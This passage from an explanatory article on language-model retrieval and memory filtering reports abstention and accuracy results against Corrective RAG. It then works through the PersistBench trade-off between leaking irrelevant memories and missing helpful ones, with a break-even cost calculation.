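Hossain and colleagues argue that the system also became more selective. Of its refusals and noncommittal answers, 72.5% were appropriate, compared with 55.3% for Corrective RAG. Their threshold tests suggest it could abstain less. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.80, both unsupported claims (32.1%) and abstentions (28.4%) fell, although the system explained conflicts slightly less well.

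On ordinary questions, the method scored within a point of Corrective RAG. It took 1.7 times as long as plain RAG, while Corrective RAG took 2.9 times as long.

The method still relies on the small model to identify what each passage is about. If the 60-day clause comes from client B's contract and the question is about client A, the passage should get almost no evidence because it doesn't apply. If the small model misses this, the system will report a disagreement between two contracts that are both correct.

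### When is a filter worth its cost?

The trade-off between ignoring bad context and using good context isn't fixed. Across the 18 models in *PersistBench*, those that let fewer irrelevant memories leak into their answers tended to miss helpful memories more often, but the correlation was weak (−0.38). A model or filter that judges relevance better can improve on both, while a stricter threshold excludes more good context along with the bad.

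For a given filter, the balance depends on how often users ask each kind of question. Let *L* be the share of questions where an irrelevant memory could leak into the answer, and *H* the share where a memory would help. The model-based filter reduced leakage by 19 points and increased failures to use helpful memories by 8. If both failures are equally costly, the filter is worthwhile when

19*L* > 8*H*

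Questions at risk of leakage must be at least 42% as common as questions at risk of the other failures. The strict threshold reduced leakage by 50 points but raised the other failures by 77, so questions at risk of leakage would have to be about one and a half times as common as the others to offset the increase.

These break-even points probably make the filters look better than they would in ordinary use, where there is less leakage to prevent than in *PersistBench*. The two failures also rarely do equal harm. A recipe assistant that fails to account for a peanut allergy could put someone in the hospital, while an irrelevant mention of the user's typewriter collection is only annoying.
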